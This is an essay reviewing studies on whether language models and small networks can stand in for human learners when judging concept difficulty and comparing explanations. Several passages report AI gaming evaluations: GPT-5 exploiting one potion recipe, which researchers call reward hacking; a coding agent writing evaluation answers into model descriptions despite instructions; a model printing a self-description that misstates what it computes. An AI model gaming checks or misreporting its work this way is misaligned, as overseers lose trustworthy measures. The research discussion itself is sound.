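Researchers often turn a visual task into text before giving it to a language model, so the model doesn't have to interpret an image. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. People saw the grids as pictures, while the models got either pictures or grids of numbers, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour.

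| Solver | Numbers | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

o3 scores slightly higher than people on the puzzles, but it receives the colours as numbers, which have an order that the colours in a picture lack. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the rarest numbers, sort them and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. A person looking at the picture has no reason to put red before blue, so this rule would never occur to them.

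Beger and colleagues found that the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. The comparison is somewhat uneven because people's rules came only from puzzles they had solved. Even so, an agent that answers correctly may have learned a different concept from the one the researcher wants to teach.

### Order of examples

People learn some categories better when examples come in blocks, with all of one category before any of the other, and some better when the categories are interleaved. Noh and colleagues found in a 2016 experiment that blocks help when a simple rule separates the categories, such as "short lines are A", and that interleaving helps when no simple rule does.

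*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) reproduced both effects in small neural networks. Each item had two features, such as a line's length and angle. In the simple version of the task, one feature decided the category, and in the "rotated" version a combination of the two did. One network learned only by updating its weights on the examples. Another had already been trained on thousands of similar tasks until it could learn a new one in context.

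| How the network learned | Simple rule, blocked | Simple rule, interleaved | Rotated, blocked | Rotated, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its weights | 50.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 97.9% |
| In context | 99.1% | 88.9% | 70.9% | 62.8% |

(The top row gives accuracy on the studied items and the bottom row on new ones.)

The network that learned by changing its weights scored 50% after blocked training because learning the second category erased the first (catastrophic forgetting). When the researchers let the practised network change its weights too, it behaved like people. It solved the simple task in context, where blocked training helped. On the rotated task it made many errors in context, so its weights changed more. Its accuracy on the studied items then reached 100% with interleaved training but 62% with blocked training.

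The network agrees with people partly because it had been trained only on blocked tasks with simple rules. In the study's second task, which involved placing coloured animals on a grid, a network trained on rotated tasks showed the opposite pattern. Whether a rule counts as simple therefore depends on which features the learner is used to.

Language models had no such special practice, but they also did better with blocks on the grid task, as people had in an earlier experiment. Llama 2 placed 94% of new animals correctly after blocked examples and 83% after interleaved ones. GPT-3.5 scored 96% and 79%, though with only 80 trials per condition the difference wasn't statistically significant. On the rotated grid, Llama 2 placed about 24% correctly and GPT-3.5 almost none. An agent that learns only in context may therefore fail on a concept that has no simple rule, even if people could learn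 it slowly through practice. An agent that learns by fine-tuning might instead do better with interleaved examples when people need blocked ones.

Another kind of ordering helps people but not networks. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) showed people a ring of images and digits and asked which digit went with a particular image. The answer was always three steps clockwise from it, but people could also memorise the digit for each image. After training on varied images, people were 86% correct on new ones. After training on a few images repeated many times, they were 17% correct on new images but 97% correct from memory on familiar ones. Small transformers, the type of network that language models are built on, showed the same trade-off.

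The researchers then gave two groups of 50 people both kinds of training in opposite orders. The group that saw varied images first did better on new images and just as well on familiar ones, but there was only weak evidence that more people in this group acquired both skills. The transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first. A researcher who used these networks to plan a course for people would have concluded that it shouldn't be split into stages, even though people do well if the varied stage comes first.

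### Choosing what to study

In the potion game that Molinaro and colleagues used, 175 people and five models chose which of six potions to work on. Each recipe needed two or four ingredients in the right order. After 144 rounds of free choice, a surprise test covered all six potions. People got no extra reward for learning the recipes.

| Learner | Correct while learning | Correct on the test | Chose the same potion again |
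|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept making that potion. Its median test score was 17%, the score a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. The researchers call this reward hacking, which seems a bit harsh because nobody had told the models to learn every recipe. Most of the human players did explore, although they hadn't been told to learn every recipe either.

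GPT-5 would make the recipes look either much easier or much harder for people than they were, depending on which column a researcher used. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its test score only to 32%, and asking it to act like a student in a psychology study left it at 23%. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 18% when it played through the same web page as people.

In most proxy studies, the researcher picks the examples, so the agent can't choose which ones to learn from. People always have some choice because they can stop paying attention, so predictions based on the agent will overestimate how well people learn when they get bored.

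### What people learn and agents miss

Some differences, most clearly in perception, make concepts look harder than they are. On ConceptARC pictures, people scored 73% and the three models about 5%, yet a substantial share of the models' rules had the right idea. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they couldn't draw the answer. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have rejected concepts that people find easy and that the models had partly understood. These models date from 2025, and better vision should reduce the problem.

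People can also be better at working out rules from text. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that on a puzzle about Afrihili, a constructed language, people averaged 89%, OpenAI's o1 48% and Claude Opus 31%. These people were presumably strong solvers, since they were contestants in the competition's hardest round. But ordinary participants learned the concept "same color as another object", and Loo and colleagues' models failed on it.

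Physical experience should help people with a concept like "would tip over if you nudged it", and a learner in a classroom can see which example the teacher lingers over. A text version of the lesson removes both kinds of help. None of the experiments above measured how much losing them matters.

An agent's failure at a task doesn't show that people would succeed at it. Rada and Lisý found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten games of Connect Four against a search program. They describe the game as one a casual player can master, but no people played against the program, and a casual player might have lost too.

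### Do more capable agents make better stand-ins?

Capable agents may be better guides to human difficulty because weak agents fail for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as misreading the format or losing track of the instructions. A strong agent's remaining mistakes should reflect the concept's difficulty. Results on the linguistics puzzles support this. The puzzles come in five levels, set for human contestants, and the stronger models' scores fell steadily as the level rose. GPT-5 scored 0.81 on the easiest level and about 0.31 on the hardest, while weaker models showed no consistent pattern. With only five levels, though, these results don't show that GPT-5 could rank puzzles within a level.

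One argument against using a very capable agent is that it makes too few mistakes to rank concepts by difficulty, as happened with the medical questions that Li and colleagues tested. It also recognises more concepts from training and can succeed in ways that people can't. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four models at repeated rock-paper-scissors against bots with predictable habits. The strongest models won more often than people. The researchers also had an AI system write short programs that imitate each player, and the program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked its opponent in more detail than the one for people. Yet the same sorts of bots tended to be harder for both people and models.

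That result suggests that as agents become more capable, forecasts of people's scores suffer more than forecasts of which concepts people will find harder. A stronger agent is probably better for ranking concepts by difficulty if the test is hard enough that the agent still makes mistakes. But capability is not all that matters. In the potion game, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated its choices about as often as people did, while GPT-5, also a leading model at the time, behaved nothing like them. None of these studies taught the same concepts to weak and strong agents and checked whose difficulties more closely matched people's.

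### How to find the cause of a gap

Each cause suggests a change to the lesson that would expose it, ideally made for agents and people alike.

| Cause | Manipulation | Sign that the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Rename the features, respell the words or delete an example that the answer depends on | Renaming hurts the agent much more than people, or the agent still answers correctly after the deletion |
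| Memory | Remove old examples from the agent's input, or let people look back at theirs | The gap between the agent and people narrows |
| Computation | Limit the agent's reasoning and take away its code tools | The agent's gain falls most on concepts that people find hard |
| Input format | Give both learners pictures, or give both text with labels that have no natural order | The agent's score or its stated rule changes with the format |
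| Order of examples | Teach the same examples in blocks and interleaved | The agent and people do best with different orders |
| Choice of what to study | Let some learners choose their examples and give others a fixed set | The gap is much larger when learners choose |

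## Do agents and people benefit from the same explanations?

Agents and people tend to do best with the same explanation of a concept when the choice of explanation greatly affects how well people do. When the effect is small, an agent's ranking of the explanations is a poor guide to which one works best for people. However, most studies compare only three or four explanations, and few measure learning.

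Choosing between explanations should be easier for an agent than ranking concepts. Prior knowledge of a concept inflates the agent's scores with every explanation, so it may not change which explanation scores highest. But the agent's other advantages can distort the comparison if they help more with some explanations than others. For example, people lose track of long explanations more easily than agents do, so an agent's scores may make long explanations look better for people than they are.

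### Predictors that see what participants see

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes SimEvals, an early method for comparing explanations that doesn't use language models. For each type of explanation, the researchers trained a separate machine-learning model to answer a human study's questions from the information participants would see. If the model trained with one type of explanation is more accurate than the model trained with another, the first type probably contains more information relevant to the question. The researchers meant the method to help choose what to test on people, and they warn against treating a model's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy.

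The explanations being compared describe how much each feature of a case, such as a person's age, mattered to an AI system's prediction. LIME estimates this by fitting a simple formula to the system's behaviour on similar cases. SHAP divides the credit for the prediction among the features. A GAM, or generalised additive model, adds up a separate effect for each feature, so anyone can read the effects directly.

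In one task, participants decided whether a system's output would rise if a certain feature increased. In another, they decided whether the system had been trained on faulty data, in which the average age replaced some people's real ages. Each task had 80 online participants, 20 for each explanation, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. The table gives accuracy on the test questions, with the predictors' results for the largest amount of data.

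| Task | Explanation | Predictor | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Fault in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

For both the predictors and people, LIME was by far the best explanation for the first task, while SHAP and GAM were much better for the second. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because a researcher who assumed that one explanation was best for both tasks would have chosen badly for one of them.

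The rest of the order is much less clear. On the first task, people did slightly worse with SHAP or GAM than with no explanation, while the predictors did slightly better. None of these differences in people's performance was statistically significant. The predictors' order also changed with the number of training examples. With 16, it matched the human order for all four conditions, but with 1,000 the bottom three were reversed. Chen and colleagues caution that small differences between predictors may not carry over to people.

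For a third task, they compared their predictors with an existing human study. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had students predict an AI system's output on new cases before and after seeing explanations of example cases. For a system that predicted whether people earned over $50,000 a year, LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Anchors, which explains a prediction with a rule that almost guarantees it, raised it by 5.0 points. Only LIME's gain was statistically significant. The predictors also did best with LIME, then Anchors, then no explanation.

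The predictors had an easier test than the students, which makes the match less impressive. Hase and Bansal explained only the example cases, since an explanation of a test case can reveal the answer. Chen and colleagues describe giving their predictors an explanation of each test case too, which may be why accuracy with LIME reached 100%. They also left out three of the five methods in the human study, saying that none had outperformed LIME and Anchors. But one of the three had raised students' accuracy by 5.3 points on the same data, slightly more than Anchors. Including it would have been a harder test of whether predictors can distinguish between explanations that are similarly useful to people.

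### A test with fraud analysts

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared SimEvals with professionals doing their own job. The professionals were fraud analysts who reviewed online purchases, each described by 112 features, in an earlier study by Amarasinghe and colleagues. They also saw an AI model's estimate of the probability of fraud and, in some conditions, an explanation listing the six features that most influenced that estimate. The measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better.

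| Explanation | Fraud model alone | Predictors | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| None | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |

No explanation gave the predictors or the analysts a statistically significant improvement over the fraud estimate alone. Martin and colleagues count this as initial evidence for SimEvals, but note that the sample was too small to detect modest effects. With about 500 purchases per condition, both comparisons could easily have missed real differences, which may or may not have been the same for predictors and analysts.

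The predictors and the analysts also both did worst with LIME, but this may just be because the purchases in that condition were harder. Each condition used different purchases, and the fraud model, which is never given an explanation, did worst on the LIME purchases too.

The predictors were also no better than the fraud model's estimates at predicting which purchases an analyst would call fraudulent. They had been trained to detect fraud, not to reproduce analysts' mistakes. SimEvals can therefore show that an explanation contains little useful information, but a person may be unable to use information that a predictor uses easily.

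### Language models replay a human study

A language model can read the same instructions as a human participant and needs no special training for each explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven models to repeat an experiment by the psychologists Celar and Byrne that compared two ways of explaining an AI system's decision. A causal explanation gives a reason, such as that someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving because they drank five units. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as drinking only three units.

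Participants first rated how helpful the explanations were. They then predicted the system's decisions on new cases without explanations and said how confident they were. The cases were about either drinking and driving or the safety of an unfamiliar chemical. Celar and Byrne obtained nine results by testing, for each of the three measures, whether the type of explanation mattered, whether familiarity mattered, and whether the effect of one depended on the other.

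The best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, reproduced six of the nine results. All seven models came closest to people on predictions and did worst on confidence. The agreement on predictions is encouraging, since predictions on new cases are the best measure of learning here. But only three of the nine results concern which type of explanation is better overall, so a model could match six without being much use for choosing between explanations. Some of the agreement may also be luck, because the researchers tried several set-ups for each model, and with only nine results to match, one set-up was likely to do fairly well.

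The set-up considerably affected how well models matched people. Averaging repeated runs improved the match in 11 of 14 comparisons and left the other three unchanged. Models that could see their own earlier answers generally matched people better than models that saw each case in isolation, though their results varied more. Llama 3 8B matched people more closely than the larger Llama 3 70B. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

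### Explanations that people like

Researchers often ask people to rate explanations because ratings are quicker to collect than test scores. Language models can learn to predict these ratings fairly well. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) had 206 people rate 30 counterfactual explanations on eight criteria, including trust and completeness. The researchers sorted the average ratings into low, medium and high. On six explanations held back for testing, Llama 3 70B chose the right category 59% of the time, and 81% after fine-tuning on ratings of the other 24.

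Predicted ratings would help a teacher only if people learned more from the explanations they rated highly, and there is little evidence that they do. Hase and Bansal didn't find that students' ratings predicted how much an explanation helped them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that even the higher-rated explanations written by language models gave people no advantage over learning by themselves, although this comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis.

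An experiment in *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) shows how ratings and accuracy can diverge. In the experiment, 127 people, divided into three groups, predicted whether an app would judge someone to be over the alcohol limit. In the first phase, each person made 40 predictions and saw the right answer after each one. One group also got a counterfactual explanation and another a causal one, while the control group got only a statement of the outcome. The second phase had 40 new cases with no feedback or explanations.

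| Group | Accuracy over both phases | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The group given causal explanations was slightly more accurate than the control group, which received no explanation, but less satisfied and less trusting. These differences weren't statistically significant. If developers had chosen between the two conditions using a model that predicted satisfaction perfectly, they would have given no explanation, even though accuracy was slightly higher with the causal one. Domnich and colleagues also warn that developers might tune explanations to score well with the model that rates them.

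### Ranking explanations of a model's concepts

None of the studies above tested explanations of concepts that researchers find inside AI systems. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to compare such explanations. A language model reads about the concepts that matter to a text classifier and, in some versions, sees example texts with the classifier's outputs. It then predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts, without further explanation. Comparing its accuracy with that of a model that got no explanation shows how much the explanation helped.

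Poché and colleagues tested five methods of extracting concepts, including sparse autoencoders. They ran 24,560 combinations of classifier, text collection, method and prompt on GPT-4o mini, for about $7. The best method was non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the classifier's activations into parts that can only add to each other. Sparse autoencoders tied for second. Two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, did worse than giving no explanation.

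They also found that describing a concept by listing the words that activate it most strongly worked better than choosing a label from a set that OpenAI's o1 had generated.

The explanations clearly helped only when the researchers hid the category names, for example by replacing "Surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o mini seems to have sorted the texts without using the concepts. People could do the same, so a test with people would need to hide the names too.

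Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave nearly the same ranking of methods as GPT-4o mini, so the ranking doesn't depend on one model. People might still rank the methods differently, because models may agree with each other more than with people, as with ratings of exam questions. Poché and colleagues say they have no proof that people would give the same ranking. As evidence that models can stand in for people, they cite work by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues, which rests on a single human study.

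### Five human studies and 14 models

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapting five published human studies for 14 language models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They aimed to reproduce the ranking of the explanations rather than their scores, because earlier research had found that models often get the main effects right but the averages wrong.

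The five studies include the experiment by Warren and colleagues and one by Bhattacharya and colleagues, in which 70 healthcare professionals each used one of three dashboards to improve a diabetes classifier by changing its training data. The other three were about relying on AI advice when guessing people's incomes, following an AI system's suggestions after it rejects a loan application, and choosing a recommended film. The table gives the average Spearman correlation across the 14 models.

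| Study | Explanations compared | Average correlation | Models with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a film | 6 | 0.76 | 14 |
| Teaching | 3 | 0.71 | 13 |
| Relying on advice | 3 | 0.67 | 14 |
| Improving a classifier | 3 | 0.57 | 12 |
| Following loan advice | 200 plans | 0.51 | 14 |
| All five | | 0.65 | 14 |

(The last row gives each study equal weight.)

The 0.65 average includes a loan study that didn't measure rank agreement between models and people. For that study, Kenny and colleagues correlated how small the changes in each suggested plan were with how willing the model was to make them. They had no human ratings of the same plans, but people had been more willing to make small changes, so a positive correlation matches the direction of the human result. They note that the correlation in people was only moderate, so a model with a correlation of 0.76 isn't necessarily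 more like people than one with 0.50. Without the loan study, the average would be about 0.68.

In the film study, people and models only rated how likely they were to see the film. Of the five studies, only the teaching study was designed to test which explanation helps someone learn.

Individual models' averages ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. More capable models didn't reliably do better, as GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.61. Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with OpenAI or Qwen models, which is reasonable but tentative advice because the 95% intervals are wide. They run from 0.66 to 0.90 for GPT-5 mini, 0.40 to 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.26 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5 122B, the second-best model.

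### Teaching an artificial concept

Kenny and colleagues didn't give the models the original alcohol task. The app in that task used the Widmark equation, a well-known formula for estimating blood alcohol. The equation was probably in the models' training data, so the models might have been able to calculate the answer without an explanation.

They replaced it with an artificial task that has the same number of features and mix of types, but gives them names such as X1 and X2. A hidden formula determines whether the answer is 0 or 1. Every model saw the same five examples with their answers. In the causal condition, the prompt also named one feature as part of the reason for each answer. In the counterfactual condition, each example came with an altered version that had the opposite answer. The models then answered 300 new questions in each condition.

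Eight of the 14 models had the same order of conditions as people: counterfactual, then causal, then control. Five had a correlation of 0.5 with the human order because two neighbouring conditions were swapped. The other model, Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of −0.5.

### When does the order survive?

Kenny and colleagues also worked out when a model with the wrong scores will still get the order right. Let $H_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$ and $M_i$ the model's. The model's error on that explanation is

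$$e_i = M_i - H_i.$$

For two explanations $i$ and $j$, subtracting one model score from the other gives

$$M_i - M_j = (H_i - H_j) + (e_i - e_j).$$

Suppose that people do better with explanation $i$, so that $H_i - H_j$ is positive. The model will also do better with $i$ whenever

$$|e_i - e_j| < H_i - H_j.$$

The model preserves the human order if the difference between its two errors is smaller than the human gap, however large the errors are. Two thermometers that both read 20 degrees too high will still show which of two rooms is warmer.

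In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 61.4% with causal ones, a gap of 2.2 points. The table shows what would happen with three invented pairs of errors.

| Error, counterfactual | Error, causal | Model's score, counterfactual | Model's score, causal | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +21 | 83.6% | 82.4% | kept |
| +18 | +21 | 81.6% | 82.4% | reversed |
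| +25 | +20 | 88.6% | 81.4% | kept |

In the first row, the errors differ by one point, which is less than 2.2. In the second row, they differ by three points, and the model ranks the wrong explanation higher. In the last row, they differ by even more, but the order is still right because the larger error favours the explanation that people already do better with. The condition therefore guarantees the right order but isn't always necessary.

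The SimEvals results are a real example of this. When asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, people did 4.3 points better with GAM than with SHAP. The predictors overestimated people's scores by 17.8 points for GAM and 23.5 for SHAP. That 5.7-point difference was larger than the human gap, so the predictors ranked SHAP above GAM. Between LIME and SHAP, the human gap was 28 points and the errors differed by only 6.8, so the predictors ranked the two in the same order as the human results.

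A gap between explanations can also disappear if a model gets almost everything right. If people score 80% with one explanation and 60% with another, but a model scores 98% with both, its scores are 18 and 38 points above theirs. These errors differ by 20 points, the full human gap, so the model's scores can't distinguish the explanations. Kenny and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked models to guess people's professions from short biographies. The models did so well without help that the researchers left this task out of their main results.

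The condition explains why a ranking succeeds or fails, but researchers can't use it to check a forecast in advance because it depends on the human gap and the model's errors, which they can calculate only after testing people.

### How strong is the teaching result?

Kenny and colleagues found that eight of 14 models ranked the three conditions in the same order as people, and 13 correlated positively with people. Three conditions can come in only six orders, so a model that ranked them at random would match people's order one time in six and correlate positively half the time. Out of 14 such models, about two would match and seven would correlate positively.

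The models aren't independent. They learned from much of the same text, several come from the same company, and all of them saw the same five examples and 300 questions. Eight or more exact matches would happen by chance about once in 1,500 tries if the models were independent, but about one time in six if they were effectively copies of one model. The strength of the evidence is somewhere between these extremes, and adding more models of the same kind wouldn't help much.

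The human order is uncertain too. In the human experiment, the group given counterfactual explanations differed significantly from the control group, but the group given causal explanations didn't differ significantly from either. A separate test found a trend in the order counterfactual, causal, control, but the difference between the first and last groups can account for most of such a trend. Kenny and colleagues recruited no new participants and treated the published order as fixed, so their intervals reflect only variation in the models' answers.

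This affects the two main results differently. With three conditions and no ties, a model's correlation is positive exactly when it ranks counterfactual explanations above the control. The 13 positive correlations therefore mean that 13 models matched the best-supported human result. The eight exact matches also depend on where causal explanations ranked, which is unclear from the human data. Warren and colleagues published their data, so anyone could repeat the comparison and account for the uncertainty in the human scores.

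Ranking the explanations by how much information they add would also have given the same order as the human results, without running a model. The counterfactual prompt contained ten labelled cases, while the other two contained five. The causal prompt had the same five cases as the control plus a hint about each. The models might still be useful, but showing this would require a case where the explanation with more information is worse for people, perhaps because it is too long or confusing.

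The artificial task also means that people and models weren't learning the same concept. Avoiding the Widmark equation was sensible, but people already have beliefs about how weight and a full stomach matter when drinking alcohol, and they have none about X1 and X2. The learning conditions also differed. People had 40 practice cases with feedback and had to remember what they learned, whereas the models had five examples that stayed in view during the test. Giving people the artificial task would mean both groups were learning the same concept, and Kenny and colleagues have released the materials.

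### Large and small differences between explanations

Kenny and colleagues also checked whether models do better when the difference between people's scores is large. They took 26 pairs of explanations from four of their studies, leaving out the loan study, and counted how many of the 14 models put each pair in the right order. More models tended to get the order right when the difference was larger (correlation 0.54). This fits the condition above, but it is weaker evidence than 26 separate comparisons would be, because each explanation appears in several pairs.

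The classifier study may show the opposite case. The differences between the three dashboards were small for people, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had correlations of −0.5. Their intervals ran from −1 to about 0.5, so these results are compatible with almost any order of the dashboards. The scores were also coarse, because the models tried to improve the classifier's accuracy on 116 cases and each case changed the result by almost a percentage point.

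Collecting more answers from a model makes its ranking more repeatable. With 100 answers per condition, the models reproduced about 93% of the pairwise orders they gave with all the data, and with 300 they reproduced about 97%. But more answers don't bring the ranking closer to people's if the model's errors are biased towards one explanation.

A researcher deciding between a worked example, a written rule and no explanation could reasonably use several models to rule out the worst option before testing people. Choosing between two wordings of the same rule is harder, because people's scores may differ by only a point or two, and an agent's scores could easily differ by more than that in the wrong direction.

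## What must hold for an explanation found by an agent to teach a person?

An explanation that taught an agent will teach a person only if six further premises hold:

1. The explanation is true of the system it describes.
2. It carries the concept, not just cues that only the agent can use.
3. The person knows its terms or can learn them.
4. It fits human time and memory.
5. The person will adopt what it teaches.
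6. What the person learns transfers to new cases and lasts.

An agent's success is some evidence that an explanation contains useful information, but almost none that people know the terms, have the time or will take the advice. Researchers have to check those things with people.

### Descriptions optimised for a language model

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, deliberately optimised explanations for machine readers. The explanations describe regression models, which predict a number from a table of features. Each regression model prints a description of itself, such as

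$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01.$$

The researchers show GPT-4o only this description and ask it questions about the regression model. For example, they ask what the model predicts when $x_0$ is 2 and the other features are 0 (the answer is 5.97), which feature matters most, or what value of a feature would produce a given output. The interpretability score is the share of questions GPT-4o gets right.

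A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, then tries to improve the regression model. It rewrites the code, including the part that prints the description, and measures both the interpretability score and how well the model predicts on 65 datasets. It records the results and tries another idea until someone stops it. Nine runs produced 467 working models. The loop used 43 questions, and the researchers held back another 157 for the final scores.

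Among existing regression models, the best predictor, TabPFN, scored only 17% on the held-back questions. Ordinary linear regression scored 69% but predicted much worse. One of the new models, HingeEBM, predicted almost as well as TabPFN and scored 71%.

The new models also helped agents analyse data. Four agents worked on 13 problems from the BLADE benchmark, with and without the new models, and GPT-4o graded their analyses out of ten. The average grade rose from 4.4 to 7.5 for the weakest agent and from 8.1 to 8.7 for the strongest. Pointing the agents to an existing package of interpretable models made little difference, so the improvement wasn't just due to the prompt recommending a package.

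The study by Singh and colleagues had no human participants. They say it is unclear how well their score reflects what people can understand, and they leave user studies to future work. This is reasonable for a project meant to build tools for agents, but a score of 71% is not enough on its own to conclude that people would understand the explanations.

### Is the explanation true of the system?

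The description HingeEBM prints of itself isn't entirely accurate. The model adds a simple part, made of straight-line segments, to a second part that corrects the first part's errors. The description includes only the simple part and reduces its segments to a single slope for each feature.

Singh and colleagues show this effect on invented data, where $x_2$ adds $1.5x_2$ to the answer when it is positive but only $0.3x_2$ when it is negative. The printed equation gives $x_2$ a slope of 1.54 everywhere. If $x_2$ is −1 and the other features are 0, the equation gives −1.65, while the true answer is −0.3. The full model should come much closer to −0.3 because its unprinted part captures the change in slope. A person who learned the equation perfectly would therefore be wrong about what the model does with negative values of $x_2$. The printout also calls the model "Ridge Regression", a different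 method from either of its parts.

GPT-4o could still answer most questions correctly, presumably because many of them involve data that a straight line fits well. At least three of the other nine models that the paper highlights also use something in their predictions that they don't print. One of these scored 80%, the highest of the ten.

A false explanation can also stop a learner from discovering the truth. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) gave people advice on unfamiliar video games. In the first three rounds, one player who had been wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous never touched them, while other players touched them five times on average.

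The most direct way to check an explanation is to compare its predictions with what the system does, on cases chosen to make the two disagree. This is easy for an equation but much harder for a sentence about part of a neural network. Researchers often compare an agent's sentence with one that human experts have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) explains why a match can be misleading.

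An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 designs and runs experiments on components of a language model, then describes what each component does. It looked competitive with experts on six tasks they had already analysed, but the experts' published explanations weren't always right. Experts had described one component as attending to the previous token (a word or part of a word), yet in 150 texts the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. Claude could also recite the published findings for one task without running any experiments, and guess something close to them for another.

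To test whether the agent was using its evidence, the researchers mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Its accuracy dropped substantially once more than 70% of the data was scrambled, so it couldn't have been relying on memory alone. However, a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well as the agent, so comparing final answers doesn't take into account whether an agent tested its hypotheses.

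Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need expert explanations. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the language model's output. On all five tasks where they tried this, the experts' groups of components did better than random groups, and the agent's groups fell in between on average. But the check only tests the grouping, so an agent could group components correctly, describe their job wrongly and still pass.

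### Does it carry the concept or only the agent's cues?

Some of the descriptions in Singh and colleagues' experiment contained answers to the 43 questions used in the loop, although the prompt had told the coding agent not to include them. These descriptions did much worse on the held-back questions. A person who studied one would learn a list of answers and little about the regression model.

New questions won't expose every cue of this kind. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a way to teach a language model a new word for a concept, such as "single-sentence answer". Training changes only the numbers that represent the new word. The researchers then ask the model what the word means, and test the definition by using it in place of the word. Some definitions, which the researchers call "machine-only synonyms", reliably produce the right behaviour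 even though people find them odd or unrelated to the concept.

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a model that had learned a new word for single-sentence answers and offered "lack" as a synonym. When asked to "give me a lack answer", the model gave much shorter answers. In a proxy study with this model as the student, "lack" would score as an excellent explanation, but it would be useless to people.

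One check is to try the explanation on a different language model. Singh and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85. But HingeEBM scored only 50% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when a description lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly.

Rewording the explanation is a stronger test than trying it on a different model, because different models may respond to the same cues. If "lack" conveyed the idea of a short answer, "shortage" should work about as well. Researchers could also ask a few people to apply the explanation to some cases before paying for a full study.

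### Does the person know the terms?

Language models are trained on text from almost every field, so technical terms rarely hinder them. But most people couldn't interpret the phrase "L2 regularization, alpha=0.01043 chosen by CV" in HingeEBM's printout. Researchers can find terms that people don't understand by asking them to define or apply each one before the lesson.

Many machine concepts have no existing term, so some researchers propose inventing new words for them. A new word lets a person and a model discuss a concept without describing it each time. But the model learns the word through training, which people can't copy, so people still need a definition or examples. New words can be a problem for models too. A study by Zheng and colleagues, cited in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that translation performance nearly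 halved on average when a recently coined word replaced a near-synonym in a sentence.

Kim and colleagues think conversation could help people learn unfamiliar concepts. In what they call agentic interpretability, a language model helps a person understand it over several turns. It tracks what the person knows and finds confusing, and the person gradually gets better at predicting the model. Unlike a printed description, the model could detect that someone doesn't know a term and explain it. The proposal includes hypothetical examples but no experiment.

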